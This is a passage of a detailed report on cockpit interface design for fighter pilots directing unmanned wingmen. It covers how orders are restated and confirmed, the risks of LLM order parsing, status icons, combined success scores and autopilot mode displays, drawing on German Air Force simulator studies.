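When the pilot leaves fields empty, the software fills them in, which causes a different kind of trouble. Dudek's doctoral thesis, *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (2025), describes a simulator in which a fighter pilot directs three drones. Ten German Air Force pilots used it to fly a mission against two missile launchers and then support ground troops. Dudek then replayed the mission with each pilot, asked what they had been trying to do,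 and judged whether they had used the right function for it.

He recorded 178 situations in which the pilots used a function correctly and 39 in which the function did not serve their purpose. In 16 of the 39, the pilot had accepted a default height for a reconnaissance task that put the drone above the cloud, where it could not take usable pictures. In nine others, the planning software gave the task to a different aircraft from the one the pilot had in mind. The drones generally had the right action and the right target in these cases, and the misunderstanding was in details that the pilot had not stated. (The counts do not give an error rate, because Dudek merged consecutive uses of the same function.)

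When a pilot created a task through the touchscreen menus, its settings, including the default height, appeared in a window on the main display. Some pilots noticed the problem early, but it delayed the reconnaissance considerably for others. Showing the settings gives the pilot a chance to catch a mistake, but it doesn't draw attention to a wrong value when most values are usually right.

### Calling a play

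The Playbook approach, which the human-factors researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman set out in the 2000s, borrows from team sports, where a coach calls a play by name and the players already know their parts. An operator can likewise call a whole manoeuvre by name and leave the details to the machines, or fix some of those details, down to which vehicle goes where. Because the plays are defined in advance, the software has fewer possible meanings to choose from when it interprets an order.

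A NASA system for following airliners from the ground shows how a play can reveal the software's interpretation of an order. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues gave the operator 13 plays for events such as a medical emergency. Calling a play starts a program that ranks possible diversion airports. The call also opens a checklist that shows the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue, so that neither waits for the other.

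In one example, the medical play recommended Cheyenne over Denver, although Denver was closer. The display showed that the play gave extra weight to medical facilities and that Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. An operator who cared more about landing quickly could change the weights and rerun the ranking. "Medical emergency", like "northern area", is open to interpretation, and the weights show how the software interpreted it.

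Four airline dispatchers and two pilots tried the system while following up to 30 simulated flights. They could call plays in both halves of the test, but only one half included the electronic checklist and the table of factors and weights. They rated their confidence in their chosen diversions at 7.8 out of 9 with these features and 6.3 without them. All six preferred having them. These are opinions from a very small group, and the extra confidence is useful only if the decisions are at least as good as those made without the features.

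The US Defense Department's IMPACT project used plays to direct several kinds of unmanned vehicle to defend a military base. When an operator calls a play, a planner proposes which vehicles should carry it out and by what routes, and the operator can review the proposal before the vehicles set off. *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) reports that the first evaluation had seven participants. Seven people are enough to find awkward parts of an interface, but far too few to measure how often reviewing a proposal catches a rare misreading.

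The name of a play can mislead a pilot. In Dudek's simulator, a drone on a combat air patrol points its sensors in a direction the pilot has chosen and attacks enemy aircraft as they approach. Under the example order, the drone would only report. A pilot who called a combat air patrol but remembered it as a watching task would get a wingman that opens fire, and a preview of the route would look the same for both tasks. A restatement of a play therefore has to include any action that could do serious harm, even if every pilot has learned the play in training.

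### Previewing the plan

In Dudek's simulator, the pilot can check a spoken order in two stages. The head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's view ahead, first shows the words the software recognised. This is a readback, and it can reveal recognition errors. A separate screen then shows the resulting plan, with the new task assigned to a drone and placed among its other tasks, and the pilot says "Accept" or "Decline". The plan is closer to a restatement, because it shows how the software would act on the words. In comments on the voice method, pilots asked for the recognised command on the main display, and Dudek also records a request to highlight the target and the chosen drone while the pilot gives the order.

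In the same simulator laboratory, Heilemann and colleagues tested how much planning software helps with such plans. The pilot sees a timeline with a row for each aircraft, boxes for its tasks and the travel time between them. If an aircraft lacks the equipment for a task, its row has no slot for that task. In one version of the system, the pilot arranges the tasks by hand. In the other, the software inserts a new task and moves any later tasks that depend on it. The pilot can let the software choose the aircraft, or specify the aircraft, the place in the sequence or the exact time.

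Eight German Air Force pilots flew four missions each, two with each version. Assigning a task took 0.9 seconds less on average with the planner. This figure probably understates the benefit, because it excludes assignments that took longer than 20 seconds, most of which were planned by hand. The planner's advantage was clearer when other tasks depended on the new one.

The pilots made three errors when planning by hand and two when using the planner. On average, they took about 180 seconds to find and correct an error by hand and about 20 seconds with the planner, because it flagged the conflict. With only five errors, these averages are very uncertain. They also concern plans that contradict themselves, for example because one task has to wait for another. A patrol of the wrong northern area would not contradict anything in the plan, so the planner would not flag it.

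Heilemann and colleagues acknowledge that a technically correct plan may not match "the user's intention". The pilots could give a task to the whole team and let the planner divide it up. The planner distributed 105 tasks this way, and the pilots later moved nine of them from their own fighter to another aircraft. The researchers take this as evidence that pilots can spot the planner's wrong decisions. But pilots are bound to notice unwanted work assigned to their own aircraft, so the result is only weak evidence that they would notice a wingman heading for the wrong place.

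In a second set of missions, the pilots trusted the drones enough to keep monitoring to a minimum. The researchers recommend that future studies include some planner and drone failures. High trust may be justified when nothing fails, but a study without failures cannot show whether the pilot would catch a misread order.

### Feedback from entering a task to finishing it

The pilot sees a preview at one moment but may discover a misunderstanding earlier or later. Dudek and Schulte describe what information the interface could give the pilot at each stage of a task. The right-hand column applies their scheme to the example, in which the software has wrongly chosen the planned box.

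| Stage | Feedback that Dudek and Schulte propose | Example for the patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the task | A check for settings that cannot work, with alternatives | "Patrol height too low for terrain" |
| Assigning it | A warning if it conflicts with the mission's aims or with other tasks | "Another wingman already covers this box" |
| Before the wingman starts | A description of the intended actions | The route, the planned box, the sensors and the time of return |
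| During the task | The current action, the reasons for it, expected changes and sometimes a choice for the pilot | "Flying west-north-west to planned box" |
| After the task | Success or failure, and the resources used | "Patrol complete", with the fuel used |

The description shown before the task starts is best suited to catching a wrong area. The height warning does not concern the area, and the warning about another wingman appears only if one is there. A pilot who learns of the mistake during the task has already lost some flight time, and the "patrol complete" message appears only after the wrong area has been patrolled and suggests that the task succeeded.

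Dudek and Schulte had not yet tested how these kinds of feedback affect a pilot. Dudek's thesis implements several of them. For example, when a drone starts a task, a synthetic voice announces "Blue start investigate on bravo six", where Blue is the drone and bravo six is the target. This restates the order briefly and effectively if only one object on the map is called "bravo six". If the message said "northern area" instead, it would only repeat the pilot's words, without showing which area the drone took them to mean.

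Six pilots who rated the system in a later study found the drones' behaviour somewhat harder to predict than to understand as it happened. Dudek suggests that showing a drone's next steps could help pilots predict its behaviour. One pilot reported that a drone had flown into an area covered by air defences to attack an aircraft, although its rules put survival ahead of the task. A list of its next steps might have warned the pilot, if the software had chosen that action before it produced the list.

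The thesis goes furthest with a feature Dudek calls critique. When the pilot tries to add a task to the active plan, the software checks it for problems, such as a reconnaissance height above a cloud layer. It can then suggest a correction, which the pilot can accept, override or replace with another change. Dudek built this only for faults within a single task, where software can tell a right setting from a wrong one fairly reliably. He did not implement checks for faults in the wider plan, such as a task that duplicates an existing one.

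In a study with eight pilots, Dudek compared critique with software that proposes a solution for the pilot to approve. Critique could help pilots detect the system's errors, but it took longer. Its supposed advantage is that pilots have to make up their own minds first, so the software's answer influences them less. A pilot who draws the patrol area and then compares it with the wingman's version has the same advantage. If the pilot instead says "northern area" and then sees a neat box on the map, they may assume the box is right.

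### When two readings remain

If the software has found two possible areas and cannot choose between them, it should ask the pilot a question that names both, such as "Planned box, or north of you?" If it asked the pilot to repeat the order, the pilot would probably say the same words again.

The software also needs a rule for when to ask, which could depend on how far apart the two areas are. Early in the mission they may overlap almost completely, and a question would waste the pilot's time. If they are forty miles apart, the software needs to ask. But it can ask only about interpretations it has identified. If its designers gave "northern area" a single meaning, it will fly to the planned box without asking.

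In Dudek's simulator, questions for the pilot appear in pop-up messages beside the drone, with a button for each answer. One appears if the pilot orders an attack on a target not yet classified as hostile. The pilot can classify the target as hostile or look at sensor images first. The message doesn't block the rest of the screen, so the pilot can finish something more urgent before answering.

Even so, the six pilots who rated the system disagreed about these questions. Most wanted more control over when to deal with them, and some said that they disrupted the mission. The disruption depends partly on what the wingman does while it waits for an answer. If it continues with its old task, a pilot in a fight can leave the question for half a minute, but if it circles and does nothing, the pilot must either answer at a bad moment or do without the wingman.

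An earlier study with ten officers and officer cadets compared spoken questions and answers with questions on a screen. Participants handled the spoken questions more slowly but made fewer errors. Questions that gave them more freedom to decide also took longer. Dudek favours speech when the answer matters a lot to the mission, and the screen when there is little time to answer. A question about where to patrol for the next forty minutes would usually be better spoken.

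### Orders in free speech or text

Voice orders in Dudek's simulator follow a fixed grammar, as in "Blue investigate bravo two". The pilot can name the drone, the action and the target, and can place the task before or after another one. The software does not recognise other wordings. This makes speech recognition easier and leaves little room for interpretation, because each phrase corresponds to one type of task and each target has its own name.

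Dudek tested the speech recogniser on 370 recordings, including some from speakers whose voices were not in its training data. It got at least one word wrong in 2% of commands without background noise and 5% with noise. At the 5% rate, a pilot who gives twelve orders has about a 46% chance of having at least one misrecognised, if the errors are independent. The system can reject errors that produce an invalid command, but only the pilot can catch those that produce a valid order for the wrong drone or target.

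A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, could remove the need for a fixed grammar. The pilot might say, "Keep an eye on things up north until you have to go home, and shout if you see anyone." A speech recogniser turns this into text. The interface passes the text to the model along with the tasks the wingman can perform, the named areas on the map and the positions of the aircraft. The model fills in a task form, and conventional software checks it and plans the route.

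The model handles unusual wording well, but the form it fills in doesn't show how certain each part was. The pilot said to report aircraft, but the model may have guessed the height and chosen one of two northern areas. All three look equally definite on the form. Conventional software can reject a height below the ground or an area that doesn't exist, but it can't reject the planned box, which is a valid place to patrol. A fixed grammar usually rejects an unclear order, so the pilot has to repeat it, whereas a language model is more likely to accept the order with the wrong meaning.

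This makes a restatement more important and affects how designers should produce it. If they ask the model to summarise the order, it may fluently rephrase the pilot's words instead of reporting what it entered on the form. Simple software can avoid this by inserting the form's values into a fixed sentence. The sentence will be dull, but if the form contains the planned box, it will show the planned box. The display could also mark which values came from the pilot's words and which the model supplied, so that the pilot knows which to check first.

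The interface could have the model interpret the same order several times and, if the interpretations differ, ask the pilot which is right. For example, if one uses the planned box and another uses the airspace to the north, the interface can ask which area the pilot meant. Disagreement is stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is of a correct interpretation, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

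An error rate from one test of such a system would not transfer easily to another. A test with five tasks and clearly named targets is much easier than a mission in which two areas could both be "north". Accuracy on clear orders also does not cover unclear ones, for which the pilot most needs a restatement. It would be more useful to measure how often the system turned an order into a valid but wrong task, and how often the pilot noticed before the wingman acted on it.

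### Whether confirmation takes too long

A pilot in a fight may not have time to approve every order. The six pilots who rated Dudek's system considered it very important to be able to give orders that take effect at once, without a review, especially for moving drones around and for attacking air defences that appear without warning. Four of them also asked for an abort command to get a drone out of danger. Heilemann and colleagues likewise concluded that assigning tasks may take too long in time-critical situations.

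Confirmation can also introduce errors. Twice in Dudek's study with ten pilots, a pilot changed the plan but activated it only much later, so the change had no effect in the meantime. If a pilot forgets to press "accept", the wingman does not carry out the order, even if it interpreted the order correctly.

Confirmation doesn't stop every mistake either. In another of Dudek's experiments, eight pilots used three drones to stop tanks and amphibious vehicles from crossing a river. They had orders to spare the Humvees, and they had to confirm each plan before it took effect. Excluding the first mission, in which some pilots may have misremembered the briefing, the drones still attacked 12 of 528 Humvees. Pilots who picked the wrong symbol on a crowded screen could have caught the mistake by checking the plan, but this wouldn't have helped those who mistook a Humvee for a tank, because the plan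 would have matched what they expected.

A check is worthwhile if it takes less time than it saves on average. The average saving is the chance of a misreading, multiplied by the share of misreadings the check catches and the time each one would waste. Suppose a check takes five seconds and catches 80% of misreadings. If patrolling the wrong area wastes ten minutes, the check is worthwhile once the software misreads more than about one such order in a hundred. If the order is a short move and a mistake wastes only thirty seconds, the software would have to misread about one in five.

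These numbers are illustrative, and a second of a pilot's attention during a fight is worth much more than a second of a wingman's flight. But they show why a single rule for all orders works badly. The interface can instead require more confirmation when an error would do more harm or when the pilot couldn't undo it.

For a short move in safe airspace, the wingman can go at once while the map shows its route. It can also start a patrol at once, restating the order aloud during the first few seconds. If the pilot needs ten seconds to notice the wrong area and correct it, the wingman will have flown about 1.3 nautical miles in the wrong direction, a small error worth accepting to avoid a delay. But the pilot cannot take back an attack, so the wingman should state the target and wait for approval.

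Some parts of an order are harder to undo than they look. Once the wingman has switched on its radar, an enemy may have detected it, and switching the radar off won't undo that. The interface can split such an order, letting the wingman set off immediately but keep its radar off until the pilot confirms the area. A short move can also be irreversible if it takes the wingman into range of an enemy missile. The level of confirmation should therefore depend on the current situation as well as the type of order.

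This has some support from the six pilots, who were fairly positive about critique when the mission's goal was at stake and more divided otherwise. One suggested letting the pilot choose whether to receive critique in less serious cases. A sensible limit would be to keep confirmation on for anything the pilot cannot undo.

The scheme has a weakness when the software itself decides how serious an order is, because it judges its own interpretation of the order. If it mistakes an order to inspect a target for an order to attack, it will ask for approval and the pilot can correct it. If it mistakes an order to retreat from a missile for a routine move, it may send the wingman the wrong way without waiting for approval. When the software finds more than one plausible reading, it can require the level of confirmation needed for the most dangerous one. When it finds only one, the pilot has to rely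 on the restatement and on seeing which way the wingman turns.

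## How the wingman's state is reduced to a picture read at a glance

Once the wingman sets off, the pilot follows its progress in short glances between other jobs. The wingman can report hundreds of values, from fuel flow and hydraulic pressure to radio signal strength, and many of them change every second. The designer has to choose which values stay on the screen, which the software combines into simpler ones, and which stay hidden until the pilot asks for them.

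### From fuel readings to minutes on station

Suppose the wingman on the northern-area patrol has 900 kg of fuel and burns 20 kg a minute. It needs 300 kg to fly home and must land with 100 kg in reserve, which leaves 500 kg for the patrol, or 25 minutes. The pilot needs that last figure to decide when to send a replacement, and can do without the others on most flights.

The single figure depends on the assumptions behind it. If the software picks a base eighty nautical miles farther away than the one the pilot expects, the flight home takes ten minutes longer at 480 knots and burns another 200 kg, so the display shows 15 minutes. A pilot who sees only "15 min" may suspect a fuel leak. Showing the base's name beside the figure would explain the difference and take up little room.

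Designers can find out which values to keep by asking pilots what they must decide. Neubauer, Schwerd and Schulte (2024), in *Integrating Rasmussen's SRK Taxonomy in a Future Fighter Cockpit Design Process*, interviewed three German Air Force fighter pilots for about two hours each. They took the pilots through invented missions phase by phase and asked what information each decision required. This method, called goal-directed task analysis, starts from the pilot's goals rather than from what the aircraft measures, so it leaves out values that affect no decision. But pilots can only describe decisions they foresee, and hardly anyone has led unmanned wingmen. Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge that they held only one round of interviews and had no experts check the results.

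### The abstraction hierarchy

A list of useful values doesn't show how they affect one another. The abstraction hierarchy, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed, describes a system in levels, usually five, from its purpose at the top to its physical parts at the bottom. For any function in between, the level above shows why it is needed and the level below shows how it is done. For example, a wingman's radar detects aircraft so that the patrol can cover its area, and it does this with a transmitter, an antenna and a power supply.

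*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) applies this to a fighter pilot who manages several drones. The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), drew up the hierarchy with military pilots. The first two columns of the table give their levels. The third applies them to the earlier example of a wingman whose radar has lost most of its range.

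| Level | Contents | With a weak radar on patrol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected success of the mission | Falls |
| 2 | Compliance with the mission's objectives; level of risk | Compliance falls |
| 3 | Tasking, timing and resource efficiency; risk to the pilot's fighter, its drones and other friendly forces; risk of a mishap | Tasking is abnormal |
| 4 | Physical functions, such as flight and weapon performance | Detection range is short |
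| 5 | Physical elements, such as the engine and hydraulics | Transmitter is faulty |

A pilot can read the table upwards to learn what the fault will do to the mission, or downwards to find its cause. This works only if programmers have built in the connections. If the software has no rule linking radar range to the patrol, the fault appears at the bottom while the top three levels still show as normal.

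### Ecological displays and dark ones

Ecological interface design, an approach from Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente, uses the hierarchy to draw the relations that govern a system, so that the operator can see them instead of working them out. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes one such display for battery-powered drones that search an area. Dark shading on the map marks ground that a drone has covered, and light shading marks ground it has yet to cover. Ground that it can't cover before the battery runs low has no shading. A yellow line means that the drone has enough battery to reach a waypoint but not to get back, and a red line means that it can't reach the waypoint.

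The same review reports gains from ecological displays in other fields. In one study, operators in the petrochemical industry scored higher and diagnosed faults better with an ecological display than with their existing one. But a fighter pilot may have only a second or two to look at the screen, too little time to study it as a plant operator can.

That is a problem because ecological displays tend to be crowded. Friedrich and Vollrath (2021), in *Human–Machine Interface Design for Monitoring Safety Risks*, point out that these displays show so many variables and relations that operators need extensive training to benefit fully from them. Their example is the same battery display, which is hard to take in at first glance.

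At the other extreme, a display that follows the dark cockpit principle shows only deviations from normal. In Airbus airliners, for example, most of the lights on the overhead panel stay off while the systems are normal, so any light deserves a look. A dark display is quick to scan but does little to help the pilot work out how one fault affects the rest of the aircraft. A blank screen can also mean that data has stopped arriving.

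A misread order triggers no warning, because the wingman is carrying out the task as its software interpreted it. The display therefore needs to keep the current task and its location visible even when there are no warnings.

### Why one red icon stands out

Psychologists study visual search by timing how long people take to find a target as the number of other items increases. If each extra item adds to the time, people are checking the items in turn. If the time stays about the same, they are taking in the whole scene at once, which researchers call parallel search.

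The difference matters on a busy screen. Suppose a pilot needs half a second to respond to a single icon, and each further icon adds 30 milliseconds when the search goes item by item. With a hundred icons, a search through all of them takes about three and a half seconds. In a parallel search the pilot still needs only half a second. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

Parallel search works when the target differs from everything else in one basic property, such as hue, size or shape. A red icon stands out among grey ones, and a circle can stand out among squares. It usually fails when only a combination of properties identifies the target, such as a red radar icon on a screen that also has red engine icons and grey radar icons. Friedrich and Vollrath draw on earlier work that names three helpful conditions: the target contrasts with its background, a single feature defines it, and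 the operator already knows what it looks like.

Their own display, for a ground operator supervising small drones over a city, applies these ideas in a grid with a column for each drone and a row for each function, such as range or the data link. The background is dark grey and normal icons are a slightly lighter grey. An icon turns cyan for an expected change, yellow for a caution and flashing red for a warning. With eight drones there are about a hundred icons, all grey when everything is normal.

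The grid also keeps some of the relations that an ecological display would draw. In one example, a drone's battery fails, and the icons for electrical supply, range and compliance with commands turn yellow in its column. Selecting the range icon shows that the drone can no longer finish its route but could fly straight home with 200 metres of range to spare. The operator can guess that a battery fault has cut the range, and can confirm it by selecting the electrical supply icon.

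A coloured icon stands out only when few others are coloured. If jamming affects four wingmen at once, dozens of icons may turn yellow or red together, and the pilot then has to search them one by one while also dealing with the jamming. Grouping the icons that share a cause would help, as would a single message identifying the jamming.

The usefulness of an icon also depends on the threshold at which it changes colour. In the drone display, a ground speed 1 m/s above plan leaves the icon grey, and a deviation of more than, say, 5 m/s would turn it yellow. A tighter limit reveals trouble earlier but produces more false cautions. If each of a hundred icons has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning yellow needlessly in any minute, the pilot gets about six false cautions an hour, which probably makes yellow easy to ignore.

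A more conspicuous alert can get a slower response, since an alert that attracts attention may also distract people from the task they have to carry out. Einhäuser, Neubert and colleagues (2024) report this effect in *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase*, which describes four eye-tracking experiments. They used an abstract laboratory task, so the result doesn't give a brightness limit for a cockpit, but it is a reason to test a flashing red icon before adopting it.

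In the city display, the drone's map symbol turns red when the drone has a serious fault. Military maps conventionally use red for hostile forces, so on a fighter's tactical map a pilot might briefly mistake such a symbol for an enemy aircraft. A separate fault mark beside the symbol would avoid this.

### The experiments behind the colours

The German Aerospace Center has tested this family of displays several times, mostly with small groups. Friedrich (2017), in *Development of a Status Display for Supervisory Control*, had four pilots supervise five large drones in a simulator. In the first scenario, they changed the drones' height, speed and heading for air traffic control. In the second, they had to identify the reading behind an engine failure. In interviews afterwards, all four said that the icons were intuitive and that the division into normal, caution, critical and changing states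 was reasonable.

Friedrich and Vollrath tested the city display with seven drone experts, six of whom held a drone licence. They worked online with mock-ups showing eight drones. Three scenes were still images, each with two drones in an abnormal situation. The fourth was a video in which every drone encountered an abnormal situation. All seven participants identified every critical event, but one couldn't find the cause of a drone's poor position accuracy.

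| Questionnaire | Scale (higher is better) | Mean of seven participants |
|---|---|---|
| Display complexity | 1 to 6 | 4.69 |
| Situation awareness | 0 to 6 | 4.97 |
| Ease of use | 0 to 6 | 5.12 |

All seven participants succeeded, but with so small a sample, as many as a third of such operators could still miss something. The participants also knew they were looking for faults and spent about five minutes on each still scene. The result shows that people can understand the display when they study it, but not that a pilot would notice a yellow icon in a one-second glance while flying.

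In *Display Design to Support Efficient Search in Safety Risk Identification*, Friedrich (2023) developed a way to calculate how strongly a colour stands out and tested it in two visual-search experiments. Friedrich aimed to give the most urgent state the most conspicuous colour, so that people would react to it fastest. The results supported light grey for safe states, cyan for less critical notices, and yellow and red for critical states.

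### The fighter-cockpit design of 2026

The 2026 design by Ernst and colleagues applies the scheme to a fighter pilot whose drones follow a plan from mission-planning software. The pilot supervises the plan, chooses between alternatives the software proposes, and can adapt them. The screen has a large map, an overview of the plan, and a panel for details.

Only the top three of the five levels stay on the screen. The overview shows the mission's expected success as a bar with a percentage, above one bar for compliance with the objectives and another for risk. The third-level icons appear under each of these two lower bars, in light grey if all is well, yellow for a moderate deviation and red for a significant one. The pilot clicks an icon to open the lower levels in the details panel. The timing icon, for instance, opens a timeline of every drone's tasks. Ernst and colleagues describe the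 design as a blend of the ecological and dark approaches, because the purpose and main functions are always visible but only deviations have a conspicuous colour.

The earlier grid has a column for each drone, whereas the new overview covers the whole plan and has one risk icon for all the pilot's drones together. The overview therefore needs only about seven icons instead of a hundred. But if the risk icon turns red, the pilot has to look at the map or the details panel to learn which drone is in danger.

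In the main scenario, eight drones are attacking an airfield when a surface-to-air missile system appears near the runway. The success bar drops, and the icons for tasking and for risk to the drones turn red. The software proposes two new plans, which appear beside the old one with the same bars and icons. The map draws plan A in blue and plan B in brown, so the pilot can see which drone would go to which target. The pilot learns that the old plan has failed and roughly why. Which further reasons to show for each new plan is a separate design question.

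Ernst and colleagues leave evaluating this design with fighter pilots as a next step. They call the approach validated, but the studies they cite tested airline and drone pilots on displays that showed each aircraft's condition. Knowing that people can spot a red battery icon helps somewhat in judging the new display, but it is much weaker evidence that a pilot can make a good decision from a forecast of mission success.

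The same team's companion paper, *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026), reports a first workshop in which German Air Force pilots reviewed a mock-up. The pilots liked the layout, and the bars and icons made sense to them, but they found the risk information too detailed. They wanted more information on the map, with some items always visible and others in layers they could switch on. They disliked the text-based task schedule and asked for something closer to a map.

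The request for a better map fits the northern-area problem, where the icons stay grey when the wingman heads for the wrong box and only its route on the map shows the mistake. The workshop gathered opinions and didn't measure how quickly pilots noticed anything. A more formal flight-simulator test is still to come.

### What a score of 40% can hide

In one example from the 2026 paper, the current plan has 60% compliance with the objectives and 80% risk, and the display shows a 40% chance of mission success. The top bar is red because the drones are in serious danger and their tasks have problems.

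Ernst and colleagues describe the overall figure as the sum of the two measures below it. A literal sum would be 140%. The figures do fit the mean of 60 and 20, where 20 is 100 minus the risk:

success = (compliance + (100 − risk)) / 2 = (60 + 20) / 2 = 40

This formula is a reconstruction and does not appear in the paper. If the score is a weighted average of compliance and safety, only equal weights give 40. But other kinds of formula also fit this one example (60 minus a quarter of 80 is 40), and the numbers may be there only to illustrate the layout.

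If the reconstruction is right, the rule has odd consequences. The table compares it with multiplying the two numbers, which would give the chance of both meeting the objectives and avoiding the danger if the numbers were independent probabilities. All the plans except the first are invented.

| Plan | Compliance | Risk | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's example | 60% | 80% | 40% | 12% |
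| Meet every objective at maximum risk | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Keep the drones on the ground | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Bold attack | 90% | 70% | 60% | 27% |
| Cautious attack | 45% | 25% | 60% | 34% |

Full compliance with 100% risk and doing nothing both score 50%, higher than the first plan. The bold and cautious attacks tie at 60%, although a pilot would hardly regard them as interchangeable. Ernst and colleagues say that a human needs to make this kind of choice between more completed tasks and more surviving drones.

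Multiplication removes the first two oddities but implies that a success in which the drones are lost is worth nothing. Commanders may well accept the loss of an uncrewed aircraft to destroy an important target, but they would be far less willing to accept the same danger to the fighter. The single bar combines both risks. A designer could instead set a limit on the danger to the pilot and mark any plan that exceeds it as unacceptable, however well it meets the objectives.

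"80% risk" also needs a definition. If it is the chance of losing at least one of eight drones, each drone might have only an 18% chance of being shot down, and the average loss would be about one and a half aircraft. If it is the chance of losing each drone, the average loss is more than six. A pilot who assumes the wrong definition could reject a reasonable plan or accept one likely to lose most of the drones.

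Percentages are hard to read even when clearly defined. Cha and colleagues note that people give too little weight to changes near the ends of the scale. A rise in risk from 1% to 5% lowers the reconstructed score by only two points but means five times as many losses. They also cite research in which people made no better decisions with numerical probabilities than with words such as "likely". These findings favour the coloured icons over the percentages, provided the pilot knows what each colour stands for.

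The German design limits the damage a combined score can do by always showing the bars for compliance and risk beneath it. A pilot who looks at all three will see that the bold and cautious plans differ. Under pressure, though, a pilot may be tempted to compare only the top bars, and acting on the pilots' complaint about too much detail on risk would mean showing less of the information the top bar leaves out. It might be safer to drop the top bar when the pilot is comparing plans and keep it for routine supervision, where a sudden fall is a useful prompt to look further.

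### Displays that list the wingman's condition

*Navy League 2024* (Cushman, 2024) describes a plainer demonstration cockpit that Collins Aerospace, part of the defence company RTX, showed at a naval exhibition in April 2024. For each unmanned aircraft, the pilot sees the state of its communication links, weapons and sensors, and its remaining time on station. A display on the right shows a symbol for each aircraft's current task and the time until its next one. The company wants the pilot to grasp the state of every aircraft quickly.

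Collins was still changing the concept cockpit in response to comments from potential users, and there appear to be no published measurements of how well pilots read it. Collins also has a role in the real wingmen, as U.S. Air Force slides titled *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* pair it with General Atomics for the autonomy software of the programme's first increment. RTX's *Collins Collaborative Mission Autonomy is ready today* advertises a tablet interface for that software, but the interface may not resemble the 2024 cockpit.

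Neubauer's team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich put much of the same information into the wingman's symbol on the map. The symbol is a circle with a pointer that shows the aircraft's heading and identifies it by colour. A speed mark grows as the wingman accelerates, two coloured bars show its weapons, and a small sign shows its task. Another mark warns of significant changes in its resources. A click opens a panel with fuel, height and more about the task, and a separate page compares all the aircraft.

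| What the pilot wants to know | Collins | German Aerospace Center | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current task | Task symbol | Routes and targets on the map | Task symbol on the map |
| Timing | Time to next task and time left on station | Timing icon; timeline on request | Task time on request |
| Weapons | Weapon status | On request | Bars on the map symbol |
| Data link | Link status | Not in the permanent overview | Not among the listed items |
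| Whether the plan will work | Not described | Success, compliance and risk | Not included |

Collins's list is easier to check than a success score, because "radar failed" and "12 minutes left" have plain meanings. But the pilot still has to work out what they imply for the mission, which gets harder with each extra wingman. A patrol symbol looks the same for either northern area, so the pilot also needs the area's name or its position on the map.

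Three fighter pilots, with an average of 1,500 flying hours, tried the Munich interface in an online session. They found it useful to see weapons and task on the map symbol, but the panel got in the way because it covered targets they were trying to engage. The designers are considering a panel that moves according to the task. Any design that hides details until the pilot asks for them may have the same problem, because the details may cover something the pilot needs to see.

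### When the shape carries the warning

A display can also signal a fault by the shape of a figure. Around 1980, designers of nuclear control rooms proposed plotting eight plant readings on eight spokes and joining them with a line. The scales are set so that normal values form a regular octagon. If one reading drops, the octagon has a dent. The operator can see that something is wrong without reading eight numbers, and with practice may recognise a particular fault by its shape.

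For a wingman, the spokes could include radar range, link strength and engine condition. A spoke for the amount of fuel would shrink on every flight, distorting the figure even when nothing was wrong. The designer should instead plot fuel relative to the amount the plan expects at that moment, so that only an unexpected shortage dents the figure.

The order of the spokes affects how bad the same fault looks. Suppose the radar and a weapon both fail, so that their spokes shrink to nothing while the other six stay at full length. The figure keeps 62.5% of its area if the two spokes are neighbours, but only 50% if they are apart. Like a combined score, the overall shape depends on design choices the pilot can't see, though the individual readings remain visible.

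Measured results for distorted images come from a different task, identifying objects. Cha and colleagues describe an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which people decided whether an icon stood for something hostile (a skull and crossbones) or friendly (a dove). The icon was more degraded when the identification was less certain. People who saw only the degraded icons did better than those who also saw probabilities. This suggests that degrading an image can work well without a number beside it, but here the degradation represented uncertainty about an object, not a fault in an aircraft.

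Friedrich and Vollrath summarise studies which found that people understand an icon better if it is familiar and resembles a real object, but take longer to find one with a lot of detail. An octagon is simple and easy to find, but a dent on its left side doesn't look like a weak radar, so the pilot has to learn what it means. A small picture of a radar dish that turns yellow needs less learning. No published test appears to have compared the two designs with pilots who were also flying a fighter.

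## Showing changes of task or mode, old data and lost links

A pilot who last looked at the tablet two minutes ago remembers the wingman flying laps of the northern area with its radar on. Since then it may have turned for home. If the tablet shows the turn, the pilot only has to notice it. But if the link has dropped, the tablet may still show the laps, and the pilot won't learn of the turn by looking again.

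Airliner cockpits provide decades of evidence on showing changes of task or mode, because an autopilot also changes modes while its pilots are busy with something else.

### The flight mode annunciator

The flight mode annunciator is a strip of short codes, usually along the top of the pilot's main flight display, that names the autopilot's modes. One mode holds a heading the pilot has set, for example, and another follows a route stored in the flight computer. Active modes control the aircraft now, and armed modes take over when the aircraft meets some condition. An airliner nearing a runway may be holding a heading with the localizer mode armed. When it reaches the localizer, a radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, that mode becomes active and the aircraft turns to follow the beam.

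According to Flight Safety Foundation guidance, a pilot should be able to say at any time what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing it, and what they planned for it to do next. The annunciator helps show what the pilot selected and what comes next, but only the flight path shows whether the aircraft is complying. AINonline's *Keeping the Pilot in the Loop on Flight to Autonomy* (2020) describes a Boeing 787 fault in which the annunciator showed localizer mode while the aircraft flew straight through the beam.

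*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes mode confusion as a crew giving the wrong inputs because they believe the system is in one mode when it is actually in another. During take-off in a Boeing 737-300, for example, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, then lets the pilot move them. A pilot who abandons the take-off at 70 knots can pull the levers back without switching off the autothrottle, but if the pilot does the same at 40 knots, the levers advance again.

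### Changes that the pilot did not order

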